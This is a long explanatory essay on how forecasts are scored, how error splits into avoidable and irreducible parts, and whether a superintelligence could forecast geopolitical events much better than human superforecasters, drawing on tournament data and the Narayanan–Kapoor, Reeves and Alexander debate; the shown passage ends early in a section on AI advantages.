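# How Much More Accurate Than Human Superforecasters Could a Superintelligence Be?

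## How forecasts are scored and what a ceiling on accuracy means

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events that no formula settles, such as whether a prime minister will leave office by a certain date or whether two navies will clash this year. Governments, companies and investors often act on such judgments. Since 2011, researchers have run large tournaments to measure how good people are at making them, and a small group of volunteers, now known as superforecasters, were reliably better than the other participants.

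Superforecasters still make errors, partly because they miss information or don't think something through, and partly because some things happen that nobody could have predicted. The improvement possible for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all thinking tasks, but still subject to physical law) depends on how much of the error comes from each source. Debating that split requires a way to score forecasts and a definition of the best possible score.

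### How tournaments found the superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, funded four yearly forecasting tournaments between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

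*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Over the two years, participants answered 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average, and they could update their answers as often as they liked. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. After the first year, the project selected the top 2% (60 people) as superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

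The superforecasters did not drop back toward the average in the second year, as most of the top 2% of any large group of guessers would if they had merely been lucky. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that some of the experts the project consulted had expected them to. Their averaged forecasts that year beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

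It is harder to say how much of this was talent, because the superforecasters also had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label. This uncertainty matters less for the question of a ceiling, which should be compared with the accuracy the superforecasters reached, however they reached it.

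### The Brier score and the log score

The tournaments used the Brier score. For a yes/no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average across questions, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25 every time.

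(A warning for anyone who looks up the original papers: Mellers and colleagues add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and the same two forecasts score 0.02 and 1.62. Halving their numbers gives the 0-to-1 scale for yes/no questions, which were most of the set. The scores below are halved.)

On questions open for at least a month, the second-year superforecasters averaged about 0.125 in the first week, 0.095 in the middle two weeks and 0.035 in the last week. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.23, 0.195 and 0.13 over the same periods. In the first week, then, they did little better than someone who answers 50% every time.

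The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A 90% forecast scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a 99% forecast scores 4.605 and a 100% forecast scores infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Shading it toward 50% to look cautious, or toward 100% to look bold, worsens their score on average. Without this property, a tournament would partly measure skill at exploiting the scoring rule.

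### Splitting the score into avoidable and irreducible error

Call everything that a forecaster could know at the time of the forecast the *information set*, and let q be the best probability that this information supports. The forecaster says p. With chance q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)². With chance 1 − q it does not, and the penalty is p². The expected Brier score is therefore

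q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Add and subtract q², and this becomes

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Over many questions, then, the expected Brier score is the mean of (p − q)² plus the mean of q(1 − q). The first term is avoidable error, which is zero for a forecaster who always says q. The second term is irreducible error. It does not depend on p, so skill cannot reduce it while the information stays the same. The *accuracy ceiling* for an information set is the expected score of a forecaster with no avoidable error.

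*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses a die roll to explain why training an AI on single outcomes is so noisy. The best forecast that a fair die will land on six is 1/6. This forecast never gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and its average score is 5/36, or about 0.139. A forecast of 0% has a worse average, 0.167, but it will probably score better on any one roll. The advantage of the 1/6 forecast only shows up over many rolls.

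The avoidable part of a Brier score is the square of the error in the probability, so a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question scores only 0.01 worse. Small differences in Brier scores can therefore reflect fairly large differences in the probabilities.

The log score splits the same way. The irreducible part is the entropy of the outcome given the information, a standard measure of remaining uncertainty, and the avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p. The two scores differ most on rare events. Saying 1% when the right probability is 10% adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score, the same as saying 51% when the right probability is 60%. Under the log score, the penalties for those two errors are about 0.14 and 0.016. For forecasts of unlikely disasters, the log score therefore shows much more room for improvement than the Brier score.

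### Why good calibration is not enough

Nobody can look up q. What a track record does offer is frequencies: collect all the occasions on which a forecaster said 80% and count how often the event happened. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) runs through the same algebra with q standing for this frequency instead of the best possible probability, and arrives at a formula that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

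Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the events happened. It is zero when events happen as often as forecast, so that those given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Resolution is the spread of those frequencies around the overall average, so it is higher when a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who forecasts the overall average rate every time (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

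Suppose three perfectly calibrated forecasters answer a large set of questions on which half the events happen. The first says 50% every time. The second says 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and four in five of the "80%" events happen, as do one in five of the "20%" events. The third says either 95% or 5%, and the events happen at those rates too.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
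|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 95% or 5% | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but one has less than a fifth of the error of another. A good calibration record shows that a forecaster judges their own uncertainty accurately, but they may still be far from the ceiling on accuracy.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example of how a forecaster can lose accuracy. Half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the forecaster could tell them apart but forecasts 50% for every case. The resulting score of 0.25 consists of 0.09 of irreducible error and 0.16 of error from lumping together cases that differ, with no calibration error. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the error from lumping cases together the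 grouping loss. Adjusting the forecasts afterward cannot remove it, because every case would still get the same number, so the forecaster has to distinguish between the two kinds of case.

The superforecasters were better calibrated than the other groups, but Mellers and colleagues found that their accuracy came in large part from greater resolution.

A forecaster's score alone also cannot show how much of her error was avoidable. Suppose the 80%-or-20% forecaster is the best anyone has seen. Her 0.16 could be entirely irreducible, or it could be entirely avoidable because the true q is 0 or 1 on every question. Her record would look the same in either case. If a rival with the same information then reliably scores 0.12, at least 0.04 of her error was avoidable. But the absence of a better forecaster would not show that improvement was impossible. Some people go further and hold that the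 ceiling cannot be known at all. Mellers and colleagues say that nobody knows how close their work came to the "optimal forecasting frontier", though they think some of their questions almost certainly contained irreducible uncertainty.

### Three different ceilings

Everything above depends on the phrase "the information stays the same". Change the information set and q changes, and so does the irreducible error.

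Statisticians usually distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the forecaster does not know, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. The usual claim that more data can remove only the epistemic part is flawed, so we can't simply treat the aleatoric part as the ceiling on accuracy.

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that it makes no sense to call uncertainty reducible without specifying which data a person can get. In the paper's toy case, a hidden coin has landed heads or tails. A forecaster can collect unlimited data from one place, where the data are random noise unrelated to the coin, and has to predict the reading at a second place, which shows how the coin landed. No amount of data from the first place helps, but a single look at the second settles the question. Similarly, if a jury's verdict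 is in a sealed envelope, reading another thousand news articles about the trial may not help a forecaster predict it, but opening the envelope would reveal it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches a similar view, that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource.

The word "aleatoric" is ambiguous. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that people apply it to both die rolls and radioactive decay. A die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, and it counts as random only because ordinary models leave that detail out. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment of decay is random as a matter of physical law, so a better model would not make it predictable.

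For forecasting it is cleaner to drop the two words and name the information. There are at least three ceilings worth keeping apart.

The *public-information ceiling* is the best expected score for a forecaster who has everything openly available on the day of the forecast, such as news, statistics, market prices and the historical record. The *obtainable-information ceiling* is the best expected score for a forecaster who has everything anyone could gather, including satellite images, private records, intercepted messages and surveys nobody has run yet. The *physical ceiling* is the best score possible under the laws of nature, for a forecaster with the fullest description of the present that those laws allow.

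One tournament question shows how far apart these can be. In September 2011, it asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally stabbed one of its officers to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scale, about the score a constant forecast of 15% would have earned.

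Based on public information, the forecast was probably not a bad one, or at least its bad score does not show that it was. Someone with the patrol schedules, the positions of the fishing fleet and a file on how crews had been reacting to boardings might reasonably have assigned a higher probability. To get near 100% in September, a forecaster would have needed to know three months ahead what one man would do with a piece of glass, and whether anyone could know that is a question for physics.

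Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show how the accuracy ceilings for different levels of information are related. When one information set contains another, the irreducible error with the smaller set equals the irreducible error with the larger set plus the average squared distance between their best probabilities. Suppose public information supports forecasts of 80% or 20%, and all obtainable information supports 95% or 5%. The extra information then reduces irreducible error by 0.1125, from 0.16 to 0.0475. A forecaster who only reads the news cannot remove that 0.1125 of error, but an intelligence agency could reduce it by collecting more information.

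People who talk about "the limit" on prediction often mean different ceilings. Levy uses prices on the betting site Polymarket as stand-ins for the "true aleatoric probability" of events given the information available online. This is the public-information ceiling, although the word "aleatoric" suggests a more fundamental limit. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even very capable AI will keep running into limits on prediction, for two separate reasons. The first is that the data are missing. North Korea, for example, is hard to spy on, and before the Cuban missile crisis the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, during which CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there. The second is that the future "is not determined; it is contingent", so no amount of data would be enough.

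The Cuban case is about information that could have been obtained. It rather counts against a fixed limit on accuracy, since a flight would have changed the forecast. The missing photographs are not evidence for or against the claim about contingency, which is about the physical ceiling.

Optimists make the same mistake if they assume that because physics would allow far better forecasts, someone could make them from the newspapers. If superforecasters are close to the ceiling set by public information, an AI that reads the same newspapers can be only a little more accurate than they are, but one that can collect new data may be much more accurate. A superintelligence could improve by reasoning better from the same facts, which reduces the avoidable error, and by getting more facts, which lowers the irreducible error. A contest in which both sides read the same news mostly tests reasoning.

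All these definitions ignore how much computation a forecast requires. Suppose someone publishes the product of two enormous prime numbers and asks whether the smaller prime ends in a 7. The public information determines the answer, so the ceiling is a perfect score, but a forecaster who cannot factor the product has to guess. Even a superintelligence has finite computing power, so on some questions it may fall well short of the ceiling.

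### The same idea in bits and nats

Information theory offers a way to state the ceiling without mentioning any forecaster. Let H(Y) be the entropy of the outcome for someone who knows only the base rates, and H(Y | I) the average entropy that remains for someone with information set I. The difference,

I(Y; I) = H(Y) − H(Y | I),

is the *mutual information* between what is known now and what happens later. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calls it forecastability, and builds on a result from climate science: under the log score, mutual information is exactly the largest improvement over the base rate that any method can achieve. In the table above, base rates alone give 0.693 nats. If public information supports the 80%-or-20% forecasts and nothing sharper, it carries 0.193 nats about the outcome, and a bigger model cannot find a 0.194th.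 Only a richer information set can raise the number.

Forecastability usually falls as the horizon grows. Catt's simplest example is a quantity that keeps a fixed fraction of its last value at each step and adds random noise. If it keeps 95%, the formula gives 1.16 nats one step ahead, 0.22 at ten steps and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt gives higher figures for the later steps, but they do not follow from the formula.) If it keeps 30%, the formula gives 0.047 nats at one step and almost nothing at two. When forecastability is this low, the best forecast stays close to the base rate. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.02 nats on a yes/no question means the ideal forecaster departs from the base rate by at most ten percentage points on average.

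Forecastability need not fall smoothly as the horizon lengthens. In a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, Catt finds almost no forecastability six months ahead from the latest value alone, but about half a nat at twelve months. Those two horizons have different target dates. For a single fixed event, the ceiling on accuracy can only improve or stay the same as the date approaches, because each day's information includes the previous day's. The superforecasters' average error fell from 0.125 in the first week to 0.035 in the last, which is consistent with this, but we can't tell from it how close they were to the ceiling in either week.

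Fano's inequality turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum rate of wrong answers, for a forecaster who has to name a single outcome. In the form Catt gives, with entropy in bits and M possible outcomes, the chance of naming the wrong one is at least

(H(Y | I) − 1) / log₂ M.

In an election with ten candidates, complete ignorance means 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the available information still leaves 2.5 bits, any forecaster, human or AI, will pick the wrong winner at least 45% of the time. This version of the inequality is useless for yes/no questions, because their uncertainty never exceeds one bit and so the bound never rises above zero. A sharper version shows that with half a bit of uncertainty left, a forecaster will be wrong on yes/no questions at least 11% of the time.

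These results are exact, but using them requires an estimate of the mutual information, which takes a long and fairly stable record. Catt recommends at least 200 observations and no more than three past values as inputs. Within those limits, the estimate seems to reflect how predictable a series is. Across more than 42,000 time series, those with higher mutual information had smaller forecast errors, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.72 for five of the six sampling frequencies. The one-off political questions that superforecasters became known for, such as whether Berlusconi would resign, have no such record. Their ceiling has to be estimated by comparing forecasters or from arguments about how the world works.

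## The case that human forecasters are already close to the limit

Nobody can calculate the highest accuracy possible on one-off political questions, but some people think the best human forecasters have nearly reached it. If they are right, a superintelligence that read the same news as a good team of superforecasters would be only slightly more accurate than that team.

### A prediction about trained teams

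The best-known version of this view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control. They argue that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and their claim about forecasting is part of that argument.

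Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computers beat everyone at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, and speed is one of the few serious limits on human thinking. Most real tasks don't need that much speed. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part with a narrow tool and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI can "blow past" humans at relatively few tasks. They think that in many others, most of the error is irreducible because the events themselves are random, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

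For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is about trained humans, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that beats the average member of the public therefore hasn't refuted it, and an AI that beats one superforecaster working alone has refuted only its weakest form. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning tournament project, similarly describes superforecasting as a team process whose signal comes from combining many trained people's judgments. It adds that its Superforecasters are not the same people as the Pro Forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website that hires people with long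 and accurate records there.

The claim depends on what counts as a "simple" tool. A program that averages a team's forecasts surely does. But if the team may also consult the best AI, that AI can hardly beat the team, because the team can copy its answer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, makes this objection to the essay's broader claim that AI is never more intelligent than people working with AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the humans.

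The prediction also has no deadline and no definition of "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, took the prediction to cover at least a decade and bet against it. They gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans by the end of November 2026. But their test was easier for AI to pass, because the humans had to work without AI and AI needed only a better Brier score than a platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket.

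In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. We should see a rough tie if humans are at the ceiling, but also if AI is passing the human level on its way to becoming much more accurate.

The essay offers no measurements to tell these apart, and it makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that irreducible error is high, and that humans are near it. Suppose the irreducible error on some set of questions is 0.15 and a forecaster scores 0.20. Three quarters of her error is irreducible, so the domain is noisy, but the remaining 0.05 means that her probabilities are typically off by about 22 percentage points, since 0.22² is about 0.05. The case that humans are near the limit therefore needs evidence that more skill and information stop helping at about the level the best humans have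 reached, as well as evidence that politics is full of chance.

### Most questions as next month's weather

Daniel Reeves, who studied prediction markets at Yahoo, makes a data-backed version of this argument in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (Reeves, 2026). He writes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A game between two top sports teams, for example, is roughly a coin flip. Knowing which team is at home helps a little, and reading the star players' Twitter feeds might help a tiny bit more, but there is not much left to find after that. Reeves expects AI to become slightly but not significantly superhuman at forecasting.

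Forecasters can say little about next month's weather beyond what is usual for the place and season, such as that Phoenix will be hot in July. A political forecaster in the same position would find out how often similar events have happened, adjust a little for the details of the case, and stop. The best forecasters started this way on the question about deaths in the South and East China Seas, at roughly the historical rate.

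The comparison works less well as an event gets closer. Superforecasters were far more accurate in a question's last week than in its first, so by the end their task was more like forecasting tomorrow's weather. The comparison therefore greatly understates how much there is to know if most of the questions people care about are a few days from being settled, but it seems to fit better if they are months or years away.

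Reeves writes that "not even a superintelligence" could do much better on a sports game than a crude rule that gives the stronger team a 60% chance of winning. But he says in a footnote that this may not hold for an actual superintelligence. His prediction is about AI in the next couple of years, which he presumes will come before AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do about everything people can). His reason is that the events are chaotic. If so, that would limit any forecaster, but he does not insist on this broader claim.

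### Expensive markets and a three-number formula

Reeves's view goes back to *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), written when prediction markets were fashionable. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. For example, a contract that costs 92 cents and pays a dollar implies a 92% chance. Anyone who knows better than the market can make money by correcting it. Advocates had shown that markets often beat polls and experts, and the paper examined by how much.

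"Prediction Without Markets" used data on more than 7,000 professional American football games, 19,633 Major League Baseball games and 97 films. Games and film releases are frequent enough for researchers to measure small differences in accuracy, and their markets were among the largest and oldest. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

For football, they compared two betting markets with two statistical models and two polls. The crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of the time. The second model also used the two teams' recent records:

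chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2,

with each win rate taken over the team's last 16 games. If the home team has won 10 of 16 and the visitors 6 of 16, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or about 70%. It ignores injuries, the weather and who is playing quarterback.

One poll averaged the forecasts of people competing for cash prizes in an online contest. The other used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each week, the researchers paid 100 people there three cents per forecast, whether right or wrong, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident.

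The main measure was root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For probabilities, this is the square root of the Brier score. The baseball model had the same form as the football one, with a home advantage of 54% and win rates over 162 games. The crudest film model predicted that every film would earn the average, $8.1 million, on its opening weekend. The better one used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened.

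| Forecast | Average only | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Football, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, natural log of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% lower than the simple model's for football margins and 6% lower for films. In baseball, whose statistics have their own research journal, the two errors were equal to two decimal places. The contest entrants came within 1% of the football markets. Even the three-cent poll scored 0.47, though it was poorly calibrated.

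Goel and colleagues also checked the football market for obvious errors. They built a model that started from the market's prediction and could correct it for any bias about particular teams or about favorites. The model's error was 13.3 points, the same as the market's.

The film results are probably more interesting than the football results, because studios do not design opening weekends to be suspenseful. Football is mostly noise to forecasters, and even the market had 84% of the squared error of a model that used only home advantage. For films, the market had just 12% of the squared error of the crudest model, so film revenue is fairly predictable. Yet a simple model using two easily available numbers was nearly as accurate as the market. Its revenue forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.0, and the market's by a factor of about 1.9.

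*Predicting box office with and without markets* (McKenzie, 2013) supports the same conclusion. It compared the same film market with an online prediction game for 141 films released in 2007. Both were accurate overall, but both overestimated the earnings of low-earning films and underestimated those of high-earning ones, the game more so than the market.

Goel and colleagues found that the markets' edge over the simple model did not grow much when football teams were mismatched. They tested this because they expected readers to object that salary caps keep teams evenly matched, which might limit how well any method can predict the games. They repeated the comparison on games in which one team had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and the other had lost at least 9. These made up 37% of the data. The home-advantage model's error rose from 14.5 to 15.1 points. The simple model's error was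 13.5, the contest entrants' was 13.4, and the two markets' were 13.2 and 13.0.

For politics, the paper relied only on other people's work. Statistically corrected polls had beaten the Iowa Electronic Markets, a well-known election market. Reviews of forecasting in business and economics had repeatedly found that simple methods do about as well as sophisticated ones. The paper granted that an edge of a few percent is worth a lot to a gambler who bets thousands of times, but suggested it would rarely change a decision about policy or a new product.

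### How much of this carries over to politics

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replied to Reeves but did not claim to refute him. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above their level.

His first objection is that sports are designed to be hard to predict. Fans would lose interest if the tallest player always won, so leagues even out the talent with drafts and salary caps, and the rules give both sides the same number of players on a symmetrical field. The check on lopsided games does not convince him, and one reason to discount it, which he does not mention, is that the luck within a football game is worth about 13 points whether or not the teams are evenly matched. Picking unequal teams changes only the expected margin. The check therefore shows that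 football stays noisy when one side is stronger, but it does not measure how noisy wars and elections are.

The second objection is that a 3% gain is larger than it sounds when compared with the baselines. Knowing both teams' records reduced the error in football predictions by only 0.8 points, and going from there to the market reduced it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) He thinks the market's improvement is a large advance because it is half as big as the improvement from knowing how good the two teams were.

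This is a fair way to look at the number, but it is also the most flattering comparison in the paper. In the lopsided games, the teams' records took 1.6 points off the error and the markets took off only another 0.3 to 0.5. For films, the simple model cut the log error by 1.21 and the market cut it by a further 0.04. Alexander answers that the film model's inputs already reflected whether a film was a blockbuster or an obscure independent release, and how many people were looking it up. That is true, and the inputs may have contained even more information than he suggests. Cinemas decide how many screens to give a film partly by guessing how many people will come, so the model's screen count already included a forecast by people in the business.

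Still, Reeves can accept all of this. He argues that a small amount of easily available information contains most of what anyone can know, and whether experts helped produce it matters little to his argument.

The third objection is that world events are more predictable than sports. In Reeves's data, the football markets scored about 0.21 on the Brier scale, 0.04 better than saying 50% every time, and the baseball markets were only about 0.01 better. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, the Pro Forecasters score about 0.13 better than 50%, which would be impossible if world events were as unpredictable as football. Alexander concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports data would suggest exists.

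Alexander is right that the sports figures do not apply to geopolitics. But a large gap between guessing and expertise does not show that anyone could do better than the experts. Some geopolitical questions are very easy, such as his example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Suppose half the questions in a set are like that, with a true probability of 1%, and the other half are coin tosses. Any sensible person scores about 0.01 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.13. That beats guessing by 0.12, almost the same gap as on Metaculus, but nobody could improve on it.

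A better test would compare the best humans with a simple method on the same political questions, as the 2010 study did for sports. The geopolitical tournaments come fairly close to this. In the first week of a question, the superforecasters' root mean squared error was 26% lower than that of untrained people working alone, while the markets' error in the sports study was only 3% to 6% lower than the simple models'. The tournament comparison favors the superforecasters, because averaging the untrained people's forecasts would have cancelled out some of their individual mistakes, as it did for the polls in the sports study. Even so, skill and effort seem to have improved accuracy much more in geopolitics than in football, which counts against the idea that returns diminish equally fast everywhere.

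Alexander also had an AI repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from Polymarket and Kalshi, another betting exchange. The AI reported almost the same results, although these markets handle far more money than those in the original study. This would be decent evidence for Reeves, but Alexander could not follow the AI's reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

The case that forecasters are already close to the limit is quite good for football. With more than a billion dollars a year at stake in one state alone, gamblers probably left little useful public information unused. The case is weaker for geopolitics, because far fewer people have worked on each question and the gains from skill have been larger. Every method in the 2010 study could also have missed the same things, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence about where the limit is.

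The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Alexander himself estimates that the best possible AI would move an evenly split market only 4 to 12 percentage points toward the right answer, and the lower end of that range might count as what Reeves calls "slightly superhuman".

### What a ceiling would say about other skills

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the post that Reeves was answering, Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" for their whole view of AI. He argues that if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI surpasses the best forecasters, we should worry that it will surpass humans in other skills too. In July 2026, he expected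 to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasting as typical and chess as an exception. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, takes them to mean that, outside simple games, AI may never get much better than the best humans. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan still called their framework correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

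Reeves thinks they have the exception backwards. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things eventually, and he sees chess, mathematics and programming as early signs of this. On his view, forecasting is the odd one out. He compares the prediction to an announcement that AI will never beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game in which the players make no decisions. The announcement would be correct, and it would tell us nothing about how powerful AI could become. (He tentatively accepts persuasion as a fair test.)

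He seems to be right about mathematics at least. Irreducible error comes from the subject, and mathematical proofs have none because chance plays no part in whether a theorem holds. A limit on political forecasting would therefore not be evidence of a limit on proofs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives two cases where people mistook, or could easily have mistaken, a human limit for a natural one. Human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in geometry. The essay adds that we cannot judge how random the world is from our present level of understanding. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure humans are near the limit, but it does not show that they are far from it, and protein shapes and geometry involve much less chance than elections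 do.

Much other work depends on forecasting. A general choosing where to attack and a drug company choosing which compound to test are both predicting what will happen if they act. If an AI could not predict such things much better than a good human team, its advantage in war or business would be smaller than its advantage in mathematics. From a ceiling on forecasting, we could infer something about the limits of AI in strategy, investment and policy, but not much about its limits in engineering or programming.

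The opposite result, an AI clearly and repeatedly beating trained teams on geopolitical questions, would be more revealing. It would mean that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the human limit in one of the two areas they used to illustrate it, which would give us less reason to trust them about the other.

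## The case that much better forecasts are possible

People who expect AI to forecast far better than humans mostly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that some of the future is random, but they think the best human forecasters still make a lot of avoidable error. Nobody can prove this yet, so they argue from comparisons: how far superforecasters outperformed other people, what a computer can do that a person can't, and how much forecasting and chess have improved in the past.

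### A limit that people may be far from

Two AI researchers, Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016, argued that unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. In Lawrence's version, errors build up as a forecaster looks further ahead, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some horizon a smarter forecaster predicts no better than anyone else.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala accepted that such limits exist but argued that humans need not be near them. His main evidence was that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If looking further ahead always took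 exponentially more effort, they should not have been able to forecast three times as far ahead.

This shows that educated, interested people can fall well short of what is possible, but it is weaker evidence that superforecasters do. Looking further ahead might be easy for a careless forecaster and become very hard only near the limit. The superforecasters also worked much harder than the others, so effort explains part of the gap.

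(Sotala also has the superforecasters' Brier score falling from 0.125 to 0.035 in a year. This is misleading, because the lower figure matches their average for the last week of a question, when the answer is often nearly known.)

Sotala also cites a report that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. If so, the analysts' forecasts fell so far short of what their information allowed that outsiders with public information beat them. But the figure comes from a newspaper column, which attributed it to one unnamed participant in the project. Tetlock believed it, and the intelligence agencies had neither confirmed nor denied it.

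Sotala expects AI to forecast better partly by building larger models of how events cause one another. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would react to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala suggests that including this one factor might have improved the forecast considerably, and computer models can include tens of thousands of factors.

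The Polish case fits the opposite argument almost as well. The professor got most of the way to an accurate forecast with three numbers, as Reeves would expect, and needed one particular extra factor rather than thousands. A larger simulation helps only if the AI also knows how the parts affect each other.

Superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%, so their distinctions between, say, 3% and 4% were real. Sotala thinks an AI that weighed more considerations could make finer distinctions. The gain would be tiny, though, because rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score. Any large improvement has to come from correcting forecasts that are far off.

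The early preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues more generally that it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out exactly at the human limit. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and none of them has anything to do with how much there is to learn.

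This is a good argument about intelligence in general, but it may not hold for every task. An adult plays tic-tac-toe as well as any computer could, and this is no coincidence, because the game is so simple that anyone above a fairly low level of ability plays it perfectly. If forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling, forecasters of very different intelligence could all come close to it. Sotala also became more careful on this point. The revised abstract omits the preprint's statement that limits on prediction hardly constrain AI in practice, and the revised text adds that the size of AI's predictive advantage over people is unclear.

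### What a computer can do that people can't

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) names two advantages that language models may have over people. They can take in far more text, on thousands of topics, and they can update a forecast as soon as news arrives.

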